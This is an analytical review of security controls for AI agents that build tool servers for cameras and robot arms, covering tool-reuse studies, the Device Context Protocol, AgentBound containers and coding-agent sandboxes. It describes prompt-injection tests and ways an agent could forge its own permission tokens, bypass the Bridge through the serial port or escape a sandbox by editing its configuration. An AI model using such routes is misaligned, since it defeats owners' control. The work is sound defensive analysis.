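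The reminder was much less effective for tools the agents had written themselves. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from adopting most of the malicious projects to almost none but remained unsafe in ten of the 25 paired tasks. This is probably because hidden malicious code looks suspicious once a model searches for it, whereas a tool with a missing check looks like a working tool. A general reminder to be careful doesn't identify the missing check. Gemini 3 Pro improved a lot, from 14 unsafe cases to 4, but most of the others changed by three cases or fewer in either direction.

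Shao and colleagues' average of 65.5% counts any unsafe work on the second task, whereas Liu and colleagues' 43% counts it only if the agent had reused the stored tool. An agent that ignored its tool and wrote an equally dangerous script would have raised the first figure but not the second, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that models became safer.

Under the same definition, an agent without stored tools must have a rate of zero, because it has no tools to reuse. This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the risk emerges once models can build up tools, which they draw from every model having a rate of zero beforehand. The paper still lacks a comparison with freshly written code.

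None of the eleven published rates for malicious projects corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 371, so the researchers probably left out some runs. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B have identical results in both tests, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither problem would turn a rate of 90% into a low one, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

Liu and colleagues considered only models available by January 31, 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. A reminder had a large effect on the best models, which suggests that newer ones may do well at finding malicious code when told to look. There is less reason to expect them to do well at finding flaws in their own tools.

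### Scanning tools before an agent can use them

Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, two checks for tools that agents write. A program would scan each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent could store it, and a model would check the tool again each time before an agent used it for a new task.

Even a perfect version of the first check, the scan of new tools, would have prevented only about half of the unsafe outcomes in the paper's experiments. In 31% of the cases, on average, the tool was sound and the problem lay in how the agent used it, so the scan would have approved tools such as the one for synchronizing folders.

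Real scanners are also far from perfect. Hao and Tan built one that examines a tool server's descriptions, parameter schemas, input checks and logging. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of real problems it finds, was 0.727 out of 1. If both shares were equal, each would be about 73%, and the scanner would miss more than a quarter of the problems.

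Hao and Tan found that two kinds of problem don't appear in such a scan: an agent passing private data from one tool to another tool that sends it out, and text in an image influencing a later call. Both depend on what happens while the agent is working, so a checker needs a record of the calls. Their study covers tool servers in general, and code written by agents could contain a different mix of mistakes.

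A scanner also has to cover every route by which a tool can enter the collection. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source, self-modifying agent framework with a security scanner. They report that all 40 remained in the system afterwards, but also that the scanner blocked one that came through the route by which the agent changes itself. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a blocked attack shouldn't have remained, but either way the scanner gave almost no protection on that route.

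Octopus has two such routes, installation and repair. A scan could run after the agent writes the server and before the server starts, when Octopus currently runs only a syntax check. But the repair daemon can later rewrite any function without supervision, so the scan would have to run again after each repair.

Lin and colleagues point out another weakness of tools that agents write, the lack of an outside audit trail. The owner should therefore at least keep each version of the code and its scan results.

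The second check, at the time of reuse, addresses the problem that scanning can't solve, because a model would examine the tool together with the new task. The extra model call would make each reuse slower and more expensive. An Octopus server runs without a model during a call, and adding one would be acceptable before a robot arm starts a new job but not before each small correction of its position. Liu and colleagues tested a weak form of this check, a reminder to the working agent to consider safety when it selected a tool. The reminder lowered unsafe reuse by only eight percentage points on average. A separate model with a specific list of dangers might do better.

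### From software tools to device tools

Some of the flaws could appear unchanged in a device server. For example, a camera tool that lets the caller choose a file name could have the same flaw as the archive tool and overwrite an important file with a picture. The standard fixes would also work, because this part of the server is ordinary software.

The results for malicious projects also matter for Octopus, whose agent downloads libraries to operate the hardware. The models in the experiments received the project's code, but an agent that installs a package with one command may never read it. Every project in the test was malicious, so the 90% failure rate measures how often an agent fails to protect against a malicious library. The chance that a given installation goes wrong is lower, because most public libraries are not malicious.

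The rates for flawed tools are harder to apply to Octopus. Its tools could be safer, because Octopus gives its agent several written rules about safe tools, including a ban on tools that send raw bytes, while the prompt in the first experiment mainly encouraged the agent to create tools. But they could also be less safe, because the experiments drew on well-known software flaws that appear often in models' training data, which probably includes much less about the safe limits of an unusual motor.

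Physical danger also depends more on the situation than on the code. Suppose an agent writes a tool that returns a camera rail to its starting position, and it works on an empty table. A week later, another agent calls the tool while someone's sample is in the way. As in the folder example, the tool is sound, but its author didn't consider these circumstances. The robot dog's near-collision with a table in Project Fetch was similar.

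A code scanner can't check what happens to the physical sample. It could flag a parameter that has no upper limit, but the right limit would have to come from somewhere else. Asking a model to judge a written record has the same weakness, because the record may describe a successful movement when the sample was dropped. Better evidence would come from a position sensor, a camera or a force reading that the agent can't alter.

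Shao and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys such an agent keep a tested way to return to an earlier, safe version. This can often undo most of the damage to software if the data has a backup, but it can't restore a physical sample that a device has ruined.

Nobody has published a device version of the 25 paired tasks, but the design would adapt well. An agent could write software tools for a simulated robot arm on an empty table, then receive a similar task with an obstacle, a heavier object or a different tool in the gripper. The simulator could record collisions and excessive force directly, so no model would have to judge the outcome. Comparing these agents with a second group that writes new code for each task would finally show whether reusing a tool is more dangerous than writing a new one.

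## Device Context Protocol: checking each call before it reaches the device

The Device Context Protocol (DCP) checks each call as it happens, whereas a code scanner examines a tool before anyone uses it and so can't check what a particular caller will ask for. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a program called the Bridge, which runs on a computer between an agent and a device and refuses every call that a written list doesn't permit. Octopus leaves out this per-call authorization. Dongxu Yang, the paper's only author, did not take part in the IoT-MCP project, whose first author has the same surname.

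### The lamp's manifest

The list is a capability manifest, a short text file that gives one device's permitted commands with their units, ranges and required permissions. Yang's main example is a lamp. The version below is shortened and adds a reboot command with an invented permission name, because Yang's experiment included rebooting:

```yaml
intents:
  - name: set_brightness
    capability: lamp.write
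    dry_run: true
    params:
      level: { type: float, unit: percent, range: [0, 100] }
      fade: { unit: ms, type: duration, default: 0 }
  - name: reboot
    capability: lamp.admin
```

DCP calls each command an intent because it describes the result a person wants, such as a brightness of 60%, and leaves the electrical signal to the device. Every intent must name a capability, the permission a caller needs, but ranges are optional. In Yang's example, the fade time has no upper limit, so the manifest would allow a fade that lasts a year.

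Yang counts the unit as part of a parameter's type and claims that this eliminates a whole class of mistakes. The Bridge includes the unit in the tool's description, so a model can read that the level is a percentage. But the model sends only a number, so the Bridge can catch a confused unit only when the number falls outside the range. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a scale from 0 to 255 might send 80 to set the lamp to about a third of its brightness. The Bridge would accept this and set the lamp to 80%.

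### An accepted call and a refused one

To use the lamp, an agent needs a token, a piece of text that lists capabilities and an expiry time. The token is signed with a secret key, so nobody without the key can add a capability unnoticed. Suppose an agent has a token for `lamp.read` and `lamp.write` and wants to set the lamp to 60%.

The Bridge presents each intent as an MCP tool, so the agent calls `set_brightness` with a level of 60. The Bridge verifies the token's signature and expiry time and checks that the token includes `lamp.write`. It then looks up the intent in the manifest, confirms that the level is a number from 0 to 100 and fills in the default fade time. If the agent has marked the call as a dry run, the lamp returns the expected result without changing its brightness. Otherwise, the Bridge packs the command into a message of about 19 bytes, roughly a tenth the size of the equivalent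 MCP message, and sends it over a serial cable, Bluetooth or another connection. The lamp changes its brightness and replies `ok`.

If the agent calls `reboot` with the same token, the Bridge doesn't find `lamp.admin` in it, so it returns `capability_required` and sends nothing to the lamp. A call to set the brightness to 150 would pass the token check but fail the range check.

A dry run is more useful for a motor. In an example from DCP's recipe collection, the device can report, without turning the shaft, that a move would take it from step 1,234 to step 2,700. The device's software predicts this by counting steps, so it can't predict a collision. Yang writes that the Bridge encourages dry runs before irreversible actions, but the manifest has no setting that requires one.

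In the recipe for a door lock, the recommended settings let an agent read the lock's state and preview unlocking the door. Actually unlocking it requires `lock.admin`, which the owner grants with a separate token that expires after five minutes.

This works only if the agent can't make its own tokens. Under the project's instructions, the owner puts the secret key in an environment variable, which programs under the same account can usually read, and creates a token with a single shell command. A coding agent with a shell could therefore give itself `lock.admin` unless the owner keeps the key and the Bridge under another account.

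The default settings may also be too permissive. DCP (2026) publishes settings for connecting a simulated lamp to Claude Desktop. They include no token or list of granted capabilities, yet the instructions then have Claude change the brightness, which requires `lamp.write`. The Bridge apparently grants at least `lamp.write` when the owner specifies nothing.

The device doesn't check tokens. By default, it trusts any message it receives, so a program that can write to the lamp's serial port can bypass the Bridge. The Bridge and the device can optionally share a second secret, which the device uses to verify a signature on every message. This would stop an agent that opened the port directly, which a gateway in front of an Octopus server couldn't do. But users following the project's quick-start guide load software onto the board through the same port that the Bridge later uses, so an agent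 with access to that port might be able to replace the software that verifies the signatures.

### An experiment with 675 calls

Yang gave five models three tools for controlling a lamp, which could set its brightness, change a text label and reboot it. The models were DeepSeek V3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5. Each model received 60 adversarial prompts three times, with ten prompts for each of six problems: values out of range, confused units, wrong data types, nonexistent commands, commands beyond the caller's permissions, and prompt injection. The injections used templates from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks.

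The models made 675 tool calls. Yang recorded them and ran them through four checkers: the actual Bridge, and three others that represented plain MCP, IoT-MCP and an OpenAPI description with ranges, text patterns and permissions. A call counted as refused if the checker stopped it before it could reach the lamp. The table gives the results for the last two problems:

| What the model did | Calls | Refused by DCP | Refused by plain MCP and by IoT-MCP |
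|---|---|---|---|
| Called `reboot` because the prompt asked for it | 138 | 138 | 0 |
| Called `reboot` because of an injection | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrote the injected text into the label | 153 | 118 | 0 |

Across the last two rows, DCP refused 125 of 160 prompt-injection calls (78%), compared with 1% for the MCP baselines. The OpenAPI checker had the same totals as DCP in both categories.

The 138 refusals are closer to one test repeated 138 times than to 138 separate successes. The callers didn't have permission to reboot the lamp, and a program that checks for that permission will refuse every time. The result does show that these models usually call a dangerous tool when a prompt asks them to, so the refusal has to come from outside the model.

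The 78% mostly measures limits on text. An injection led a model to try to reboot the lamp in only seven calls, and DCP refused all seven. In the rest, the model copied the attacker's text into the label, and DCP let 35 of these calls through. The copied text could still do harm if another agent later read the label and followed it. The 160 calls also came from only ten prompts, so they are weak evidence of how DCP would handle other wordings.

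DCP refused just 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the confused-units category. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100, which is within range, so there was nothing to refuse. The low figures therefore don't mean that the range check failed.

#### The first run and the added limits

In an earlier run with 295 calls from two of the models, DCP refused 30% of the injection calls, while OpenAPI refused 50%. DCP's manifests had no way to limit text at that point. Yang added a maximum length and a pattern of permitted characters, then ran the same 295 calls again, and DCP also refused 50%.

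The second run reused the calls that had revealed the gap, so it wasn't an independent test of the fix. The final data are somewhat more independent because they include three new models, though Yang doesn't say whether the prompts were also new. DCP and OpenAPI both rose from 50% to 78% in the final data, which suggests that the newer calls were easier to catch, since better DCP checks wouldn't have helped OpenAPI. The caption of the paper's results chart still gives older figures of 50% for DCP and 5% for MCP.

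The study includes no ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often the limits would block something harmless. The example in DCP's *v0.3.1* (2026) allows labels of up to 64 characters, with letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks, but not apostrophes, so the Bridge would presumably refuse "Anna's lamp".

The percentages also describe only first attempts, because Yang checked the calls afterwards and the models never received a refusal. In normal use, an agent could read the error and try again, for instance with a shorter label.

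Yang acknowledges that the study leaves out models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The device was a lamp with three tools, and one person designed the protocol, the baselines and the tests. The permissions result should hold for other models because it doesn't depend on how they behave, but the 78% could change a lot with a different device or different prompts.

#### The time the checks take

The checks add almost no delay, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out. Across 1,000 calls to the same microcontroller board, the median round trip was 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with a simple message format and no checks. Nearly all of that time came from the serial connection and the computer's scheduling, since a DCP call took 0.02 milliseconds without a physical device.

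### Could plain MCP have done the same?

The MCP baseline apparently had no limits to enforce. Yang mentions minimums, maximums and text patterns only for the OpenAPI baseline and doesn't print the MCP schemas. The results also suggest this, since the OpenAPI checker caught most of the injected labels and the MCP checker caught none. But Model Context Protocol (2025), the version current during the study, defined tool parameters in JSON Schema, which has keywords for ranges, text length and patterns. With the same text limits as the OpenAPI description, the MCP checker would have refused the same 118 labels.

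MCP can also handle permissions, though outside the tool's schema. A server that uses MCP's optional authorization over HTTP can require a scope, OAuth's term for a permission, and refuse a call whose token lacks it. According to the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server may also list only the tools that a caller's scopes permit, so an agent without the right scope wouldn't see the reboot tool.

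But this takes more work than it should. In *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, pcarleton points out that MCP's development kits lacked a convenient way to declare which scopes each tool needs.

The study therefore mostly compares descriptions that include limits with ones that don't. DCP's advantage is that an author can't leave out the permission. This could help with generated servers, because a program can easily detect a missing field in a manifest, while a person could overlook a missing check in several hundred lines of Python.

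Yang argues that DCP's tie with OpenAPI is a success because DCP fits on microcontrollers far too small for OpenAPI software. The part of DCP on the device adds only 27.6 KB of program code and 0.6 KB of memory, which is useful for cheap hardware. But this small size isn't evidence that DCP's checks are better, because they run in the Bridge, a Python program on an ordinary computer that could also run an OpenAPI checker.

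MCP can also run on some microcontrollers. Animus runs an MCP server on a five-dollar ESP32 board, and Zephyr's *MCP Server* documents an experimental library for small networked devices. DCP could still have an advantage on chips with much less memory, but Yang has run it only on ESP32 boards.

### Harm from permitted commands

The Bridge checks each call against fixed limits, so it can't block a command only in the situations where it is harmful. An agent with `lamp.write` is allowed to turn off the lamp even when somebody is standing on a ladder, because the Bridge has no information about the room. A narrower brightness range would solve this only if it prevented anyone from ever turning the lamp off.

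A series of permitted commands can also be dangerous. Yang notes that tokens don't limit how often a caller may use a command. An agent could write a script that switches the lamp between 0% and 100% as fast as possible. At 15.6 milliseconds per call, the connection could carry about 64 calls a second, enough for 32 flashes. Flashing at much lower rates can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but every call would pass the checks. MCP's specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls, so DCP is weaker on this point, at least as specified.

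The author of a manifest has to choose suitable commands as well as suitable limits, because better commands can prevent some unsafe sequences of calls. The motor in DCP's recipe accepts a direction and a number of steps. Suppose the motor can safely travel 2,000 steps and the manifest allows up to 500 per call. Five 500-step calls in the same direction would take it past the end of its range. If the command instead took a target position between 0 and 2,000, the range check would keep the motor within its range over any number of calls, provided the device knew its starting position.

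DCP does not include programs that look for suspicious patterns across calls or safety rules that apply while a robot is acting, and Yang recommends combining it with both. Even then, a person would have to decide what counts as dangerous for a particular device.

### Who writes the limits

In Yang's examples, a developer who knows the device writes both its software and its manifest. Under DCP's instructions, the developer adds a feature by editing the manifest, writing the matching function, loading the new software onto the device and restarting the server. A coding agent could do all of this, and an owner who wanted a one-command installation would probably let it.

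This would remove much of the protection. Suppose an agent reads that a motor can turn 270 degrees, but a bracket on this arm blocks it at 180. The agent writes a server that accepts 250 degrees and a manifest that permits it. The Bridge correctly allows a call for 250 degrees, and the motor hits the bracket. The manifest adds no protection because the agent based both files on the same wrong assumption about the motor's range.

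The Bridge would still use the manifest to refuse other mistaken calls, such as a later request from another agent for a nonexistent command or a temperature of 2,500 degrees. It would also enforce the permissions the owner chose. The manifest's limits protect least where the agent that wrote them misunderstood the device.

People make mistakes in manifests too. The v0.3.1 release corrected one of DCP's own examples, in which the manifest and the device used different types for the length of a tone. Every call failed, so the mistake was easy to notice. But a range that is too wide causes no errors in normal use, and the owner might discover it only after an accident.

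Several people or programs could write the limits or check the agent's version:

| Who | What they can contribute | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The motor's mechanical and electrical limits | The bracket, load or room at a particular site |
| Owner | Local obstacles, and who may do what | Technical limits that nobody has explained to them |
| Second agent | A separate reading of the manual | Errors in the manual, and mistakes that both agents make |
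| Person who writes the device's software | Limits that still apply if a caller bypasses the Bridge | Changes to the setup after they load the software |

An owner can decide on permissions more easily than on ranges. Somebody who knows nothing about motors can still decide that an agent must not unlock the front door without asking. DCP's recipes suggest that a reviewer can recognize a dangerous command from a permission name such as `lock.admin`. But if an agent writes the manifest, it also chooses the names, and it could put unlocking under `lock.write` alongside harmless settings. The owner therefore has to check which commands each permission covers.

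An owner is less likely to notice a wrong range. If the manifest sets a limit of 270 degrees and the manual lists the same number, most people would probably approve it. A more cautious method would let the agent write the manifest but limit the initial range to a few degrees on either side of a position the owner has checked. The owner could widen the range after watching the arm move. This would be slow, and nobody has reported testing it with DCP, but it would check the limits against the actual arm as well as the manual.

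A manifest is at least practical to review. Yang's lamp manifest is about 20 lines long, a small fraction of the length of a server generated by Octopus. The reviewer wouldn't have to check whether the code enforced the limits, because the same program, the Bridge, enforces them for every device. They would still have to trust the device's software to carry out each command as described.

After the review, the agent must not be able to change the manifest, just as it must not control a gateway's rules. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, has the host register each tool under a fixed contract that records the tool's effects and whether they are reversible. The host also pins the tool's schema before any calls, which prevents later changes but doesn't correct mistakes already in the schema.

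Limits in the device's own software are harder to bypass. In an example from Animus, an agent switches on a plant's water pump, and the microcontroller switches it off after five seconds, whatever the agent does next. The manufacturers in the Model Hardware Standard could presumably provide similar limits. But if the agent also wrote the microcontroller's software, the five-second limit would again be the agent's own guess.

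An owner couldn't simply add DCP to most of the devices in the Octopus tests, because a DCP device has to run software that can process DCP's messages. The webcam and the robot arm's motors use their own message formats, so somebody would have to write a translator. *HACP* (Sun, 2026) proposes a similar protocol that might suit these devices better because it sits directly above the operating system and covers serial ports and sensors. HACP is an individual proposal and not yet a standard.

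DCP would best suit the camera rail, whose microcontroller software the Octopus developers wrote themselves. They could put the safe ranges from the rail's device profile into a manifest, and the Bridge would enforce them without relying on the agent to interpret them.

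## AgentBound: limiting what a tool server process may do

DCP controls what a caller can ask a device to do, but it doesn't limit what the tool server itself can access on the computer, such as the owner's documents. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to restrict that access without changing the server's code. A manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, and the server then runs in a container, an isolated environment with only selected files, devices and network connections.

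### From a manifest to a container

An AgentBound manifest is a short JSON file that describes the server and lists capabilities. These are types of access to the computer, such as reading files, running system commands or using the camera, whereas a DCP manifest lists commands for a device. AgentBound defines 18 capabilities. Bühler and colleagues started from Android's permissions, removed those that make sense only on a phone, and added some for desktop computers.

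In the paper's main example, a server reads source code and writes documentation for it. Its manifest lists permissions to read and write files but no file locations. When the server first runs, the user approves the code folder and the documentation file, and AgentBound starts a Docker container that can access only those. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, such as environment variables, AgentBound stops the launch. For a server that needs the internet, AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and sets firewall rules that block all other traffic.

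A server's developers can write the manifest themselves or use a generator that Bühler and colleagues built. GPT-5 mini examines the server's code and documentation five times, each time writing a draft that gives a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then combines the drafts, and ordinary code rejects any capability outside the vocabulary.

The researchers ran the generator twice on 296 of the 300 most popular servers in PulseMCP, a public directory, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. This cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest. Most of the servers needed outgoing network access (83.1%), environment variables (79.6%) and permission to read files (74.1%). Few used cameras or other peripherals, so the study provides little evidence about device servers.

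### How accurate the generated manifests are

The 80.9% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from a small number of replies. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 didn't reply. The 80.9% is 17 out of the 21 manifests that were accepted or rejected, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 60% to 92%. Maintainers who reply may also differ from those who don't.

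Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%). This figure makes the task look easier than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities, so most of the decisions are an obvious "no". By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests (58%) were identical to the handwritten ones, and another 14 differed by one capability.

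Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities the generator had left out. Omitting a capability is the safer mistake, because the server fails when it needs the missing access and somebody notices, while an unnecessary capability causes no error. But the paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which would normally mean more unnecessary capabilities than missing ones, so it is unclear which mistake was more common.

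The generator lists what the code does, so an accurate manifest could still permit too much for a server that an agent has just written. If the agent wrote a camera server that also searched the owner's documents, the manifest would include permission to read files. It would be better to base the permissions on what a server for those devices needs, and to review the code if it uses any others.

### Attacks blocked and missed

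Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound with their own server, which tried to steal a private login key. It succeeded without the container. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere. With file access blocked as well, it couldn't read the key.

AgentBound was then tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight servers, missed those in five, and stopped some of the attacks in the last, which combined several. The eight included map and weather servers that had been altered to send their requests to a different address. The firewall rules blocked those requests.

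The missed attacks stayed within the permitted access or didn't use the computer's resources at all. In one, an attacker could misuse a database through a flaw in a server that needed the database to work. In another, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the agent made through a different server. A device server could cause the same problem even if its container has no network access, because the agent that reads its tool descriptions may have that access.

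The result also depends on good manifests. For four of the servers, the manifests came from the harmless originals, so any extra access in the altered versions stood out. The researchers wrote the manifests for the other ten by hand during the tests, while also analyzing the attacks. A newly generated server has no harmless original to compare with.

The container adds very little delay. In the paper's measurements, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start, then an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux. The tests covered reading and writing files, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page, but not using a camera or serial port. A Raspberry Pi would presumably start the container more slowly, but that hardly matters for a server that runs for days.

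### A server for one camera and one robot arm

A server for a webcam and an SO-ARM101 arm needs very little. The table shows how AgentBound's vocabulary could describe this access and how an owner could enforce it on Linux with systemd, the program that starts background services on most Linux computers:

| What the server needs | AgentBound capability | systemd settings |
|---|---|---|
| One video device | `mcp.ac.peripheral.camera` | `DevicePolicy=closed`, `DeviceAllow=/dev/video0 rw` |
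| One serial port | None | `DeviceAllow=/dev/ttyACM0 rw` |
| One listening port | `mcp.ac.network.server` | `SocketBindDeny=any`, `SocketBindAllow=tcp:7777` |
| A folder for pictures and the log | `mcp.ac.filesystem.write` | `ProtectSystem=strict`, `StateDirectory=arm-server` |
| No home directory | No approved path there | `ProtectHome=yes` |
| No outbound network | Omit `mcp.ac.network.client` | `IPAddressDeny=any`, `IPAddressAllow=localhost` |

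The permission vocabulary has no entry for serial ports, which is a gap. The maintainers who replied to Bühler and colleagues named no missing capability, and the researchers conclude that the vocabulary is complete for existing servers, though they concede that the list may not be exhaustive. They classify servers that control an Android phone over a cable as needing permission to run system commands. Giving a robot arm's server the same permission would allow it far more than access to one port.

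Ordinary Linux permissions can also be too broad. In *Cannot access /dev/ttyACM0 from toolbox container*, a thread on Fedora's forum, a user's computer has two serial ports that belong to the `dialout` group, so any account in that group can use both. A reply suggests an access rule for one port and a second rule that restores the first after a restart. The `DeviceAllow` line has a similar effect for one service, as does Docker's `--device` option for a container.

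These settings name a particular port, so they can stop working if the arm reappears as `/dev/ttyACM1`. The owner can avoid this by having Linux give the arm a fixed name, but would then have to restart the server after reconnecting the arm.

The address filter in the last row would fix one of Octopus's riskiest defaults. Even if the generated code accepted connections on every network interface, only programs on the same computer could reach it. The filter treats incoming and outgoing traffic the same, though, so the server could still connect to other local programs. If the owner added a laptop's address to let the laptop call the server, the server could also contact the laptop. A firewall rule that checks which side started the connection would be stricter.

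Installing such a service requires administrator rights, whereas Octopus assumes an ordinary account. The tool bubblewrap can usually build a container without them. *Restrict bubblewrap /proc and /dev exposure (2026)*, a proposed change to another program, uses bubblewrap to replace access to the whole device folder with access to three named devices. An owner could add the camera and the arm's port in the same way.

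The agent must not be able to change these settings or start the server without them. Giving the agent's account control of Docker would let the agent bypass them. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives access to the whole computer.

### Safe and dangerous commands use the same port

Once the container includes the arm's serial port, the server can send anything through it. Linux checks permission when the server opens the port, then passes the bytes along. A message that moves the elbow by five degrees and a message that raises its torque limit are both short writes to `/dev/ttyACM0`, so only a program that can parse the motor's command format can tell them apart.

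Bühler and colleagues call access to mounted devices "all-or-nothing" and suggest that a trusted companion program could allow finer control. For a robot arm, that program would need the permitted commands and their ranges, which DCP's manifest already provides. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control (2026)*, a study of security checks for agents, argues that a boundary must examine the operation, the caller and the resource. A container restricts the resource, so the boundary also needs checks on each call.

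A container around the server wouldn't have prevented the repairs that disabled the robot arm in the eleven-hour run. The agent changed motor settings through a port that the server needed anyway, and the agent ran outside the server's process.

### Separate permissions for building and running

The short list of permissions above is for a finished server. An agent that is still building one has to list all the attached hardware, search the web and download libraries. If one set of permissions covered both stages, the finished server would keep access to a network and devices it never uses.

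AgentBound only partly separates installing a server from running it. When a container starts, Docker attaches the approved folders and devices. The container then installs the server's package from a public registry, and closes the network afterwards. A package can run code during installation, so a malicious one could have access to the owner's files while the network is still open. Bühler and colleagues don't report testing this case.

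OpenAI separates the stages more clearly in the cloud version of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase with network access installs the libraries, and the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, the system also removes any secrets that the setup needed.

A device server would benefit from a third stage between building and running, because a server can install cleanly and still fail to open the camera, as the OpenCV fault in Octopus showed. The permissions could look like this:

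| | Building | Testing | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | List all, open none | The camera and the arm | The camera and the arm |
| Network | Web search and package registries | None | Calls from approved clients |
| Server's code | The agent can change it | Read-only | Read-only |
| Arm movements | None | A few that the owner has approved | Those that a call-level check permits |

The owner should start a new process for each stage instead of changing the permissions of an old one. Linux normally checks a serial port's permissions only when a program opens it, so a program that already has the port open can keep using it after the owner withdraws permission.

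Repairs make this harder, since a repair is a small build. Under separate permissions, the agent would prepare and test a new version in the build environment. A person, or a program the agent can't modify, would then replace the running server with it. This would be slower, but a mistaken repair would have to pass a check before it could affect the arm.

### Sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

During the build, the limits come from the harness. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both have sandboxes, but their defaults differ. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Permissions*, the company's guide to approvals, and Anthropic's documentation of the Claude Code sandbox:

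| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | On | Off |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder |
| Network for sandboxed commands | Off unless the user enables it | Each new domain needs approval |
| If the sandbox can't enforce a rule or start | Codex refuses to run the command | Commands run without a sandbox, unless the user changes this |
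| Local MCP servers | Separate controls | Outside the sandbox, with the user's full access |

Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read almost the whole computer by default. The most common mistake, according to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Both companies describe their sandboxes in terms of files and network destinations, so an attached device matters mainly as a file. On Linux, Codex's sandbox includes only a few device files for basic functions such as random numbers, and none for cameras or serial ports, according to a February 2026 change in *linux sandbox (2026)*. An agent running Octopus's PROBE stage there could miss the webcam, or find it but be unable to open it. In Claude Code, a serial port is outside the folders where sandboxed commands can write, so the default rule would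 presumably block motor commands too.

Programmers who work with hardware therefore have to make exceptions. *Codex CLI for Embedded and IoT Development (2026)*, a practitioner's guide, recommends keeping the sandbox on and approving each command that loads software onto a board. A related guide, *Codex CLI for Embedded Systems (2026)*, gives a sample profile with the sandbox set to "none", though the agent still asks for approval. Turning off the whole sandbox to reach one port also removes the limits on files and the network.

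Approvals can also become too broad. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Session-wide approval is convenient for loading the same software repeatedly, but with a robot arm it could allow a later command that the user would have refused.

#### Changes to the agent's own tool configuration

An agent that can change its harness's configuration may be able to escape the sandbox. Codex keeps its `.codex` settings folder read-only inside the project, and its Linux sandbox README says such paths are blocked even when they don't exist yet. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files and to `.mcp.json`, which lists a project's tool servers. Anthropic says a command with that access could grant itself permissions or add a tool server that runs outside the sandbox. Bühler and colleagues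 cite a security company's report that a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with an agent, allowed code execution through the automatic start of MCP servers.

With these protections, a sandboxed agent couldn't register its new server in those files, so a one-command installation would need an added manual step. That step is useful because it lets a person review the server before it gets more access.

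But protecting the configuration doesn't protect the server's code. OpenAI warns that other programs may later run a script outside the sandbox in which an agent wrote it. If Claude Code starts a generated server from the project folder, that server has the user's full access, even though the agent wrote it inside the sandbox. The owner could move the reviewed code to a folder that the agent can't change and start it with the restricted settings above. The owner could also run all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, as Anthropic's *sandbox environments* describes. The camera and the serial port would then have to be available inside that container or sandbox, where the agent could use them as well as the server.

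The owner also has to test the boundary, because sandboxes can have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that Anthropic's sandbox program once failed to enforce network isolation when the list of allowed domains was empty. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. The owner of a camera-and-arm server would choose an empty list, and the server would have worked normally despite the fault. The owner could have found the fault by trying to reach an outside website from within the sandbox.
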